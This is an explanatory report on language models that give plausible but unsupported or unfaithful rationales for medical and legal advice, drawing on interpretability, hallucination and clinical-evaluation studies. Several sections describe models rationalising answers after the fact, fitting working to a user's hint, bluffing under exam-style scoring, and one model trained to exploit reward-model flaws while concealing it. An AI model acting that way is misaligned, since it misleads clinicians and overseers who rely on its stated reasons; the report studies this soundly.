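# Plausible but unsupported rationales from language models in clinical and expert advice

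## Recommendations, rationales and what it means for one to support the other

A language model asked for expert advice usually gives a recommendation (a diagnosis, treatment, legal position or course of action) and a rationale, which is the reasons, facts and sources it gives for the recommendation. The recommendation can be sound even when the rationale is false, invented or irrelevant. A professional who finds such a rationale convincing may trust the recommendation more than they should.

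*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives an example from a medical licensing question. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart where there should be two. Her mother was exposed to lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to choose the most likely finding on evaluation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose a low level of parathyroid hormone because the child had DiGeorge syndrome, a missing stretch of chromosome 22 that often leaves the parathyroid glands underdeveloped. The answer is right, but the model listed the mother's substance use among its five supporting considerations, and this is a false reason for the diagnosis. Neither lithium nor past drinking is known to delete part of a chromosome, and the heart defect that textbooks link to lithium,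 a malformed tricuspid valve, was one of the wrong options.

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which its developers train on vast collections of text to predict what comes next. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes how developers then train the model to produce arguments. They fine-tune it on good worked answers. People then compare rival answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Users can also ask for intermediate steps before the answer ("chain-of-thought" prompting), and newer reasoning models are trained to write out such steps unprompted. As Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, models therefore offer rationales by default.

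### Supported, plausible, faithful

A rationale is supported when its claims are true, its sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, and all this together gives good reason for the recommendation. A claim can be true without supporting the recommendation. The mother's lithium exposure is recorded in the chart, for example, but the step from that fact to the diagnosis is missing. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the rule that justifies such a step a warrant, and *From Answers to Arguments* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to set out its diagnoses in Toulmin's form. The step from the single vessel to the diagnosis has a warrant, because defects of that kind are common in DiGeorge syndrome, but the step from the substance use does not.

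*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a diagnosis carries obligations to check the key evidence, rule out the alternatives, resolve contradictions, consider useful tests and justify stopping there. Most short rationales would fail this standard, and many doctors' notes probably would too. It seems best to treat support as a matter of degree and ask whether the reasons are good enough for the decision being made.

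A fabricated fact, finding or source is one that does not exist, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. GPT-4o-mini would have fabricated a source if it had cited a nonexistent study linking lithium to DiGeorge syndrome, but what it did was milder and perhaps harder to notice.

A rationale is plausible when it seems reasonable to its reader, whether or not it is true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader. Textbooks discuss birth defects and exposures in pregnancy close together, so a medical student might well accept the lithium as a reason when a clinical geneticist would question it. A supported reason can also seem implausible. An absent thymus on the chest X-ray would be good evidence for DiGeorge syndrome, but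 a reader who does not know that the thymus and the parathyroids develop from neighbouring tissue might think it irrelevant.

A rationale is faithful when it names the considerations that produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to stop conflating faithfulness with plausibility. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge's belief has legal consequences. They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

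The difference between a faithful rationale and a supported one predates computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody in fact acts. Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks because some ministers hold shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is still a good reason for it. Oana-Maria Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), draws a similar distinction for models, between an accurate description of how a model reached its answer and a correct argument for that answer.

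The newborn case shows that a reason can support a diagnosis without having influenced the model's answer. Bolla and colleagues ran an ablation test, removing the stated considerations from the question one at a time and asking again. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, so that reason was good and apparently also influenced the model. Removing the jaw and palate features did not change the answer. Those features are real and do point to DiGeorge syndrome, but the model did not need them, perhaps because the heart defect was enough by itself. Removing the mother's substance use made no difference either, so that reason was neither supportive nor faithful, though plausible to some readers. A rationale could also be faithful without supporting the diagnosis. This would have happened if the model had picked DiGeorge syndrome because of the mother's substance use and its rationale had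 stated this.

A post hoc rationalisation is a rationale that a model composes to fit an answer it reached in some other way. Such a rationale can be a good or a bad argument. Lawyers routinely construct arguments for a conclusion that was settled beforehand, and those arguments are often good.

### Four combinations and what they cost

A recommendation can be sound or unsound, and its rationale can be supported or unsupported, which gives four combinations. The table shows an example of each using the newborn case, and some of the answers are invented.

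| | Supported rationale | Unsupported rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendation | "Expect low parathyroid hormone, given the heart defect and the cleft palate." | "Expect low parathyroid hormone, given the mother's substance use." |
| Unsound recommendation | "Look for a malformed tricuspid valve, given the lithium," from a chart that does not yet describe the heart. | "Expect bilateral cataracts, given the mother's drinking." |

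Unsound advice with a supported rationale is ordinary error. The reasons were good given what was known, and because they are written down, anyone who learns about the heart can see what has to change. Unsound advice with an unsupported rationale does harm if anyone follows it, and it may not look careless. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a model's answer about a patient with a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum), a narrowed urethral opening and no obvious signs of an emergency. The answer started from these facts, which were all in the case, but nothing in the text connected them to its plan, which the reviewing physician marked as clinically misdirected.

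Sound advice with an unsupported rationale looks harmless by comparison, since the patient gets the right test. Researchers have also studied it less. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) sorted earlier experiments on people working with AI by whether the advice and the explanation were correct. They listed ten works on correct advice with correct explanations and three on correct advice with incorrect explanations.

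The first harm of bad reasons is that they mislead people about when the advice would change. A doctor who has learned to treat a mother's substance use as evidence of DiGeorge syndrome will be slightly less likely to suspect it in the next baby with the same heart defect if that baby's mother used no substances. Bolla and colleagues draw a comparison with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The rule earns marks in multiple-choice exams but fails for the patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

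Incorrect explanations can also leave people with a poorer understanding of a subject, even when the advice itself is correct. Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings by architectural style. Some worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4o that was always correct and came with no explanation, a correct one or an incorrect one. Afterwards everyone sorted photographs without help, then described each style in their own words. In the unaided sorting, people who had read incorrect explanations did about as well as those who had seen only the advice (63.3% against 65.4%), but they scored significantly lower for understanding (54.6% against 62.4%). Their understanding score was also slightly below that of people who had worked alone (57.2%), though that gap could be chance. Testing only how accurately people sorted the photographs would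 have missed the difference in understanding. The participants were not experts, and specialists with firm prior knowledge might not be misled by the incorrect explanations.

A right answer with a persuasive rationale also builds trust. The user takes it as evidence that the system is competent and carries that impression into the next case. As Afolabi and colleagues note, a wrong answer can come with an equally persuasive rationale. If the earlier reasons were bad and nobody noticed, the user has false confidence, meaning more confidence in the recommendation than the evidence for it warrants. This is an argument about how trust accumulates, which the building experiment did not measure.

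A misleading explanation can do immediate harm even when the advice is correct. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. In one puzzle, the correct advice was to discard the word "flowers", but the explanation said the other words were colours when they were all names of flowers. Students answered fewer puzzles correctly when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when both were correct, and their confidence did not drop significantly. The sample is small, and some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, since the two conditions used different puzzles.

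A reader who notices that a recommendation's rationale is poor can also lose by rejecting a correct recommendation. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named a rare neurological condition that most of the participating analysts had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis, so a careful doctor would have had decent grounds for ignoring it.

### Why sound advice with bad reasons matters now

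The combination matters more as recommendations improve. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians on 76 real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and each physician separately listed possible diagnoses from the records at three points, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians. Newer models have since replaced o1.

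The task was narrower than the headlines suggested. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that it was blinded second-opinion diagnosis, not real-time decision-making or patient management. Diagnosis alone is still enough to show how bad rationales can go unnoticed. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and gives a bad rationale for a tenth of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones, nine of its ten bad rationales accompany sound advice, where no bad outcome will expose them.

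The argument depends on "equally often", which is probably wrong, because there is good evidence that right answers and good reasons tend to go together. Zhan and colleagues do call correct answers through flawed reasoning a pervasive weakness of current models, but *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on real inpatients and found a correlation of 0.85 between the scores for diagnosis and for reasoning. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians grade o1-preview's written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each in four stages. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians.

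Both results are encouraging evidence that rationales are supported, but they are much weaker evidence about faithfulness. The inpatient study concludes that its correlation rules out superficial pattern matching, which seems too strong. The reasoning score was higher for reasoning that agreed with an expert panel, so a wrong diagnosis could hardly get a high score, and the scoring method itself produces some of the correlation. A model could also reach the diagnosis some other way and then write what the experts would have written.

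### The checking argument

The usual reply to these problems is that a professional is there to catch them. Cabitza and colleagues describe the ideal as an explanation that lets the user understand the advice and so judge whether to follow it. *Critique of impure reason* likewise predicts that stated reasoning will help clinicians resolve disagreements between the machine and the expert. The checking argument, as this report calls it, is that advice with reasons is safe because a professional can review them. It has four premises.

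1. The stated facts and sources are true and bear out the recommendation.
2. The stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation.
3. A professional can tell good reasons from bad, and does so in practice.
4. The professional then relies on the recommendation accordingly.

The premise about true facts need not hold every time. The doctor loses only a few seconds if she reliably strikes out the reference to the mother's substance use. But the argument works only if bad reasons are rare or easy to spot, so it is in doubt if they are common and plausible.

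Relying "accordingly" means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is overreliance. One suspected cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This bias could lead a doctor to follow wrong advice even if they are able to spot a bad reason.

It may not matter whether the stated reasons produced the model's answer. If the newborn's heart defect is in the chart and does point to DiGeorge syndrome, the doctor has a good reason to measure parathyroid hormone, whatever went on inside the model. The belief that matters for the patient is the doctor's, and she can base it on the heart defect even if the model's answer was not based on it. This is important because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*,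 the general view is that a justified belief must be based on a reason, so having good reasons available is not enough.

The argument would be stronger without this premise, because a professional cannot check it by reading. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful and judge its plausibility instead. But without the premise, the doctor can no longer treat the rationale as a sign that the model attended to the right things, and has to verify each fact and inference as if it came from an unknown source. That is feasible for one newborn with a short chart, but much less so for a forty-page record or an unfamiliar literature, where people most want help. And if the rationale omits the consideration that drove the answer, she cannot check that consideration from the text.

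## How a language model comes to give reasons that do not support its answer

A language model produces its rationale the same way it produces its answer, by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the rationale describes how the model reached the answer, so it can leave out the consideration that led to the answer.

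### Answer first or reasons first

A model that answers first draws the answer *a* from P(a | case), the probability of each answer given the case, and then draws the rationale *r* from P(r | case, a). The rationale is generated to fit an answer already written, so it cannot have changed that answer. A model that gives its reasons first draws *r* from P(r | case) and then *a* from P(a | case, r), so the reasons can influence the answer.

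Suppose a man with one swollen, painful calf took a long flight last week and went for a run yesterday. He asks a model what is wrong, and it answers either a blood clot or a torn muscle and gives either the flight or the run as the reason. The invented figures below show how often each combination appears if he asks a hundred times.

| | Cites the flight | Cites the run |
|---|---|---|
| Blood clot | 54 | 16 |
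| Torn muscle | 6 | 24 |

Either order can produce this table. If the model gives its reason first, it cites the flight 60 times and diagnoses a clot in 90% of those cases, compared with 40% of the cases where it cites the run. If it answers first, it diagnoses a clot 70 times, then cites the flight for 77% of the clots and 20% of the torn muscles. A reader who saw all hundred texts could not tell which order the model had used. To find out, someone would have to change the text while the model is writing it. Replacing "flight" with "run" before the model answers cuts the chance of a clot diagnosis from 90% to 40%, but the same edit after the answer does not affect the diagnosis.

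Reasons that a model writes before its answer do not necessarily affect that answer. If the model named a clot as the cause 70% of the time regardless of which activity it had cited, the rationale would have no effect on the answer.

Users can require the answer before the explanation without noticing, because software often needs output in a fixed format. For example, a prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a field for the answer followed by one for the explanation. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that forcing the conclusion to come first removed the improvement in answers from a prompt designed to make a model reason in steps. But Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, found that models answering questions about images made fewer formatting errors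 when they gave the answer first, and that only larger models could reliably reason first. Developers may therefore have practical reasons to put the answer first, even though the explanation then cannot influence it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether reasoning written before an answer affects that answer. They gave five small models four kinds of two-option question. When they replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most a fifth of the time in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began. The probe was almost perfect on questions about anachronisms and social norms. It did much worse on logical deduction, where writing out the steps also improved accuracy most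 (from 65% to 90% for one model). Reasoning seems to affect the answer when the model cannot get the answer without it.

The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards the wrong answer while it was writing. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. False premises and invalid inferences are the two basic ways a rationale can be unsupported, and the same intervention produced both. The intervention is artificial, and pushing in random directions also flipped some answers, though fewer.

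### Shortcuts explained in textbook terms

An employee asks whether a non-compete clause in her contract is enforceable. A model might answer "probably not" because those words often follow such questions in its training text, and then discuss the clause's duration, its geographical reach and the employer's legitimate interests, which a lawyer would also consider. But if these factors had no effect on the answer, the model might also say "probably not" about an unusually narrow clause and give an equally professional explanation.

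The clearest evidence that a model can use one method and describe another comes from arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. They built an approximate copy of the model from "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features activated which others as it produced an answer. They then suppressed or boosted features in the original model to test whether its output changed as the trace predicted.

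When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The explanation supports the answer, but it is not faithful because it does not describe how the model reached 95.

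The medical cases in the same work are more reassuring. In one, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain under her right ribs, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked for one further symptom to check, the model chose visual disturbances and explained that her condition suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This rationale seems largely faithful. The trace ran through features for preeclampsia, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top choice became decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis active inside the model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that a model merely parroting medical text should show direct links from the words of the question to "visual disturbances".

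In another case, which was harder to interpret, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model chose to ask about chest pain and explained that it could indicate an acute heart condition such as a heart attack. But the model's features for acute coronary disease received only weak input from the symptoms he had described, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed that diagnosis against heart failure. Asking about chest pain is useful either way, so a cardiologist would probably approve the rationale without learning how the model chose the question.

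These examples show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is, because the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) offers a broader but less direct test. If textbook reasoning produces the diagnoses, similar patients should get similar reasoning. Models that diagnosed published hospital cases accurately did not use measurably more similar reasoning for similar patients than for dissimilar ones. But the similarity scores depended heavily on scoring conventions, so the measure may have missed real consistency.

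### Suggestions in the question

Lindsey and colleagues also found the model working backwards from a suggested answer. They gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. The trace showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. On an easier problem, which needed only the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and gave the correct answer whatever the hint. So the model fitted its working to the hint when it could not do the step itself. The trace did not show why the model attended to the hint.

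A patient who tells a chatbot "I'm sure this is just reflux" gives it a similar target. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had a program play patients in 1,273 cases from medical licensing questions. In one version the patient gave a balanced account. In the other the patient believed a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever seemed to fit it, but still mentioned the contrary facts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and the older GPT-3.5's fell from 64% to 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Zuo and colleagues also report that, for every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. This is weak evidence, because errors spread randomly over three wrong options would match the patient's belief about a third of the time. The fall in accuracy is more convincing. All six models tested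 are now old, and the simulated patients were unusually stubborn.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked inside three small models for the effect of a suggestion, concentrating on cases where the written reasoning never mentioned it. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict whether it would switch to the suggested answer about as well as a second language model that read the finished reasoning. The most effective suggestion was to present the model with an answer it had supposedly already given and ask it to explain. Professionals do much the same when they read a model's recommendation and then ask why.

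False statements in a medical record can have a similar effect. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarised in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts asking whether a text contained false medical information. Some texts were real hospital discharge notes into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. Others were health rumours from social media or invented cases. According to Science-Based Medicine, the models accepted the false claim 32% of the time overall, 46% of the time for discharge notes and 9% of the time for social media rumours.

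Omar told Live Science, in *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, that models judge whether a claim sounds like something a trustworthy source would write. He may be right, but the gap in acceptance between discharge notes (46%) and social media posts (9%) does not prove it. Live Science describes the same claim reworded in two styles, but the notes and posts contained different claims. The rumours in the posts were already circulating, so the models' training data probably included rebuttals of them. It is unlikely to have included rebuttals of a recommendation that two physicians had just made up. Adding a senior clinician's endorsement to otherwise identical content raised acceptance only from 32% to 35%. Larger models did better, and GPT-4o accepted only about 11% of the false claims.

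A model can also accept a claim without building a rationale on it. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), came closer to testing for such rationales. It used 300 short cases, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, HealthDay reported in *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* describes the design as unlike real practice because the deception was deliberate. But real records contain accidental errors, and a doctor who sees one repeated in a fluent rationale could mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

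### Gaps filled with likely text

A model can also invent a reason when nothing in the question suggests one. Suppose a pharmacist asks how to adjust a rarely used drug for a patient on dialysis. Even if the right figure appears only once in the training text, or never, the model has learned what such figures usually look like. It can write "reduce the dose by 50%, because the kidneys clear most of the drug" when both the dose adjustment and the reason are wrong.

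In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why training leads to this. They argue that any model that generates statements can also be used as a judge, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the judge's error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements. The exact bound subtracts two corrections, which are small when false candidates far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The model rarely misspells because spelling follows patterns that the judge can learn. When a birthday is missing from the training text, there is no pattern to infer it from, so the judge can only guess. Its error rate is then near one half, and the bound on false output is near 100%. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training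 text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

This applies to a model that has had only its initial training, even if every sentence in the training text was true. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score −0.4 on average. Kalai and colleagues compare current models to students who bluff in exams. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates.

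The incentive to make things up is probably stronger for rationales than for answers. A multiple-choice medical test usually scores only the chosen letter, so a false supporting fact does not lower the model's score.

### Rewards for convincing answers

The raters whose preferences guide a model's later training see its text but not the process that produced it, and they seldom have time to check each fact. If an invented detail makes a rationale more specific and the rater does not notice that it is made up, training rewards the detail. Raters can mark down falsehoods they recognise, and Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' output. But an invented clinical trial in a narrow specialty is much harder to spot.

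That account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that preference training produces convincing, unsupported rationales in clinical advice. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models complied with illogical requests about medicines and produced misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. This fits a tendency to please the user, so missing knowledge is not the only source of bad reasons. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) cites related evidence that a model can encode the right answer internally while writing a wrong one.

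Lindsey and colleagues examined a more extreme case, a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system that stands in for human raters. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one when they presented the same text outside a conversation. The training had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so its answers did not reveal what was shaping them. A model can therefore learn to exploit its scoring system without disclosing it, but this one was deliberately trained to do so, and ordinary training may not have the same effect.

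### Sources attached after the text

A model drafting a letter for a tenant might write that she can withhold rent after reporting a serious defect, and then add a judgment to support this. It draws the source from P(source | case, claim), so the citation fits the claim just as a rationale written after an answer fits that answer. The most likely text is a case name in the right form, from the right court and with a believable year. Letting the system search for a source after it has written the claim makes an invented case less likely. But the system is then searching for something that resembles the claim, and it may return a real judgment on the same topic that decided a different point.

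An example from Lindsey and colleagues suggests why a model gives a citation when it has no correct one to give. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known computer scientist, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features, the model eventually declined this question too. If this carries over to medicine and law, a well-known author or court does not guarantee that a citation is right, and errors of this kind may even be more common with well-known names.

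A model can also produce citation details that agree with each other but don't come from any record. The researchers traced how the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It got the year, 1995, with the same addition features it had used for 36 plus 59, in effect adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in a different addition feature, the year changed to 1998. That reference was in the text they supplied, but the same arithmetic would give an invented article a matching volume and year.

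### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models are designed to give their reasons before their answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents their output as a reasoning trace followed by the answer. How much this order helps depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. At successive points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer, made the model answer immediately, and asked another model whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

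On questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text showed a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and its written reasoning developed together. The contrast was weaker in GPT-OSS. Passages where a model backtracked or revised its reasoning appeared almost only in responses with large internal shifts, so they seem to reflect real changes. A doctor might therefore learn more about why a model gave its answer from its written reasoning on a difficult case than on a routine one. Larger models settled on an answer earlier than smaller ones on the same recall questions, which suggests that models will settle early in more cases as they improve.

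Models that act on a user's behalf must also decide whether to use a tool, for example to look something up. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes detect a reasoning model's decision to use a tool from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Pushing that activity towards the opposite decision changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

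Reasoning may partly protect a model from a user's suggestions. Zuo and colleagues had o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, make the final diagnosis from the transcripts of their biased consultations. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 percentage points for most of the models that had conducted the interviews. Some of the gain may have come from using a stronger model, or one that had not taken part in the conversation.

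A model that never learned the dialysis dose cannot recover it by reasoning longer, although it may notice that it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers both reasoning models and models that search. Reasoning before answering also does not remove the incentive to please a rater or to find a citation for a sentence already written. The explanation a professional reads is usually in the final message, which the model writes after it has reached an answer in its reasoning. That explanation may summarize the reasoning accurately, but it still comes after the answer, as it does when a model answers first and then explains.

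## Whether the stated facts and sources bear out the advice

The checking argument holds only if the facts in a rationale are true, its sources are real, and both support the recommendation. To test this, some researchers asked specialists who knew the right answer to grade a model's reasons. Others looked up the sources a model cited and compared them with its claims. The results vary widely, partly because a "flawed" rationale can mean one that misses a detail or one that cites an invented study.

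### Right answers with flawed reasons

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported an early test in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*. They gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, 207 of the picture quizzes that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for doctors. They prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer. A physician from the relevant specialty answered each quiz, then graded all three parts of the model's rationale against the journal's official explanation.

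GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the quizzes correctly. Physicians working from memory got 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and physicians who could look things up got 95.2%. The graders found a flaw in 35.5% of the rationales for the model's correct answers, about 60 of 169. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one quiz, the model correctly identified malignant syphilis from several signs but did not recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles came from the same disease. In another quiz, it chose the right option without a sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, an eye sign that looks similar but has a very different cause.

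Some of these flaws may be small, since the guidelines let graders mark a description "partially correct" for missing minor details. Graders also disagreed on some of the 34 internal medicine quizzes, which a second doctor graded. Agreement was moderate on the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and better on the reasoning (0.70).

The true rate could also be higher than 35.5%. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more quizzes correctly also found more flaws in the model's rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.92. If some specialties just had harder quizzes, one would expect the opposite, because both the physician and the model would do worse on them. Nine physicians are too few to be sure, but the weaker diagnosticians seem to have missed more flaws, even though they had the official explanation, which a doctor with a real patient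 would not have.

GPT-4V is long obsolete, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest. Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) report more recent and more alarming results in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*. Their best model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis correctly about 95% of the time, but experts judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect. The records came from 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India.

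Both numbers are less informative than they sound. Since 85% of the patients had the disease, a program that always answered "yes" would score 85%. The experts graded the reasoning for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without, so each patient changes a model's score by ten percentage points. The 68% also seems to include reasoning with minor flaws. Depending on the set-up, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fully correct reasons for one to four of the ten patients, or four to six if minor flaws are allowed.

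The researchers first told the model to output only a diagnosis. A separate prompt then supplied that diagnosis, listed twelve factors to consider, and asked for reasons for and against. The model was therefore explaining a diagnosis it had been given, so the experts could not have been grading the reasoning that led to it.

The experts rated one of Gemini's rationales a major flaw. It concerned a 45-year-old woman whose form recorded earlier pain and swelling in her wrists and small joints. Gemini cited this and added "a prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis", which was not on the form. The addition probably came from the prompt, in which case Gemini used the diagnosis as evidence for that same diagnosis. Gemini also counted it in favour of rheumatoid arthritis that her pain increased with activity and eased with rest. But the clinical team's twelve factors list the opposite pattern, pain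 that worsens after rest and improves with activity, as suggesting the disease. A rheumatologist would probably notice both errors, but a busy general practitioner could easily miss them because both statements cite relevant kinds of evidence.

### What rationales leave out

A rationale can also fail because of what it omits, even if every sentence in it is accurate. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) gives the example of a 22-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department with badly swollen lips and tongue after a football hit him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before. His blood pressure is normal, his breath sounds are clear and he has no rash. The task is to identify the most effective treatment.

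The physician's rationale starts from the earlier episodes, because swelling that recurs after minor injuries suggests hereditary angioedema, an inherited lack of a protein called C1-esterase inhibitor. The treatment is to replace the missing protein by giving fresh frozen plasma or a targeted drug. Epinephrine is the right drug for a severe allergic reaction, but such a reaction would typically cause hives, wheezing and low blood pressure.

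Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, recommended epinephrine. Its rationale was that the symptoms indicated angioedema, that epinephrine can rapidly reduce the swelling, and that plasma is used in some cases, especially hereditary ones, but is not first-line emergency treatment. The first claim is true, and the second is true of allergic swelling. The third is defensible, since hospitals that stock the targeted drugs would normally use those before plasma. The model mentioned the hereditary form but did not connect it to this patient, although the earlier episodes, the minor injury and the absence of a rash all suggested it.

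A doctor who looked up each claim would find little to correct. She would have to notice that the rationale doesn't account for the earlier episodes to catch the error, and by that point she would have nearly made the diagnosis herself.

Merenda and colleagues scored the answers of 77 models but did not count how often rationales fail like this. They largely used questions selected because most earlier systems had got them wrong. On the hard questions from the same source as the angioedema case, Llama 3.3 70B scored 13.5%, below the 17.2% for random guessing. This low score reflects how the questions were chosen at least as much as the model's ability.

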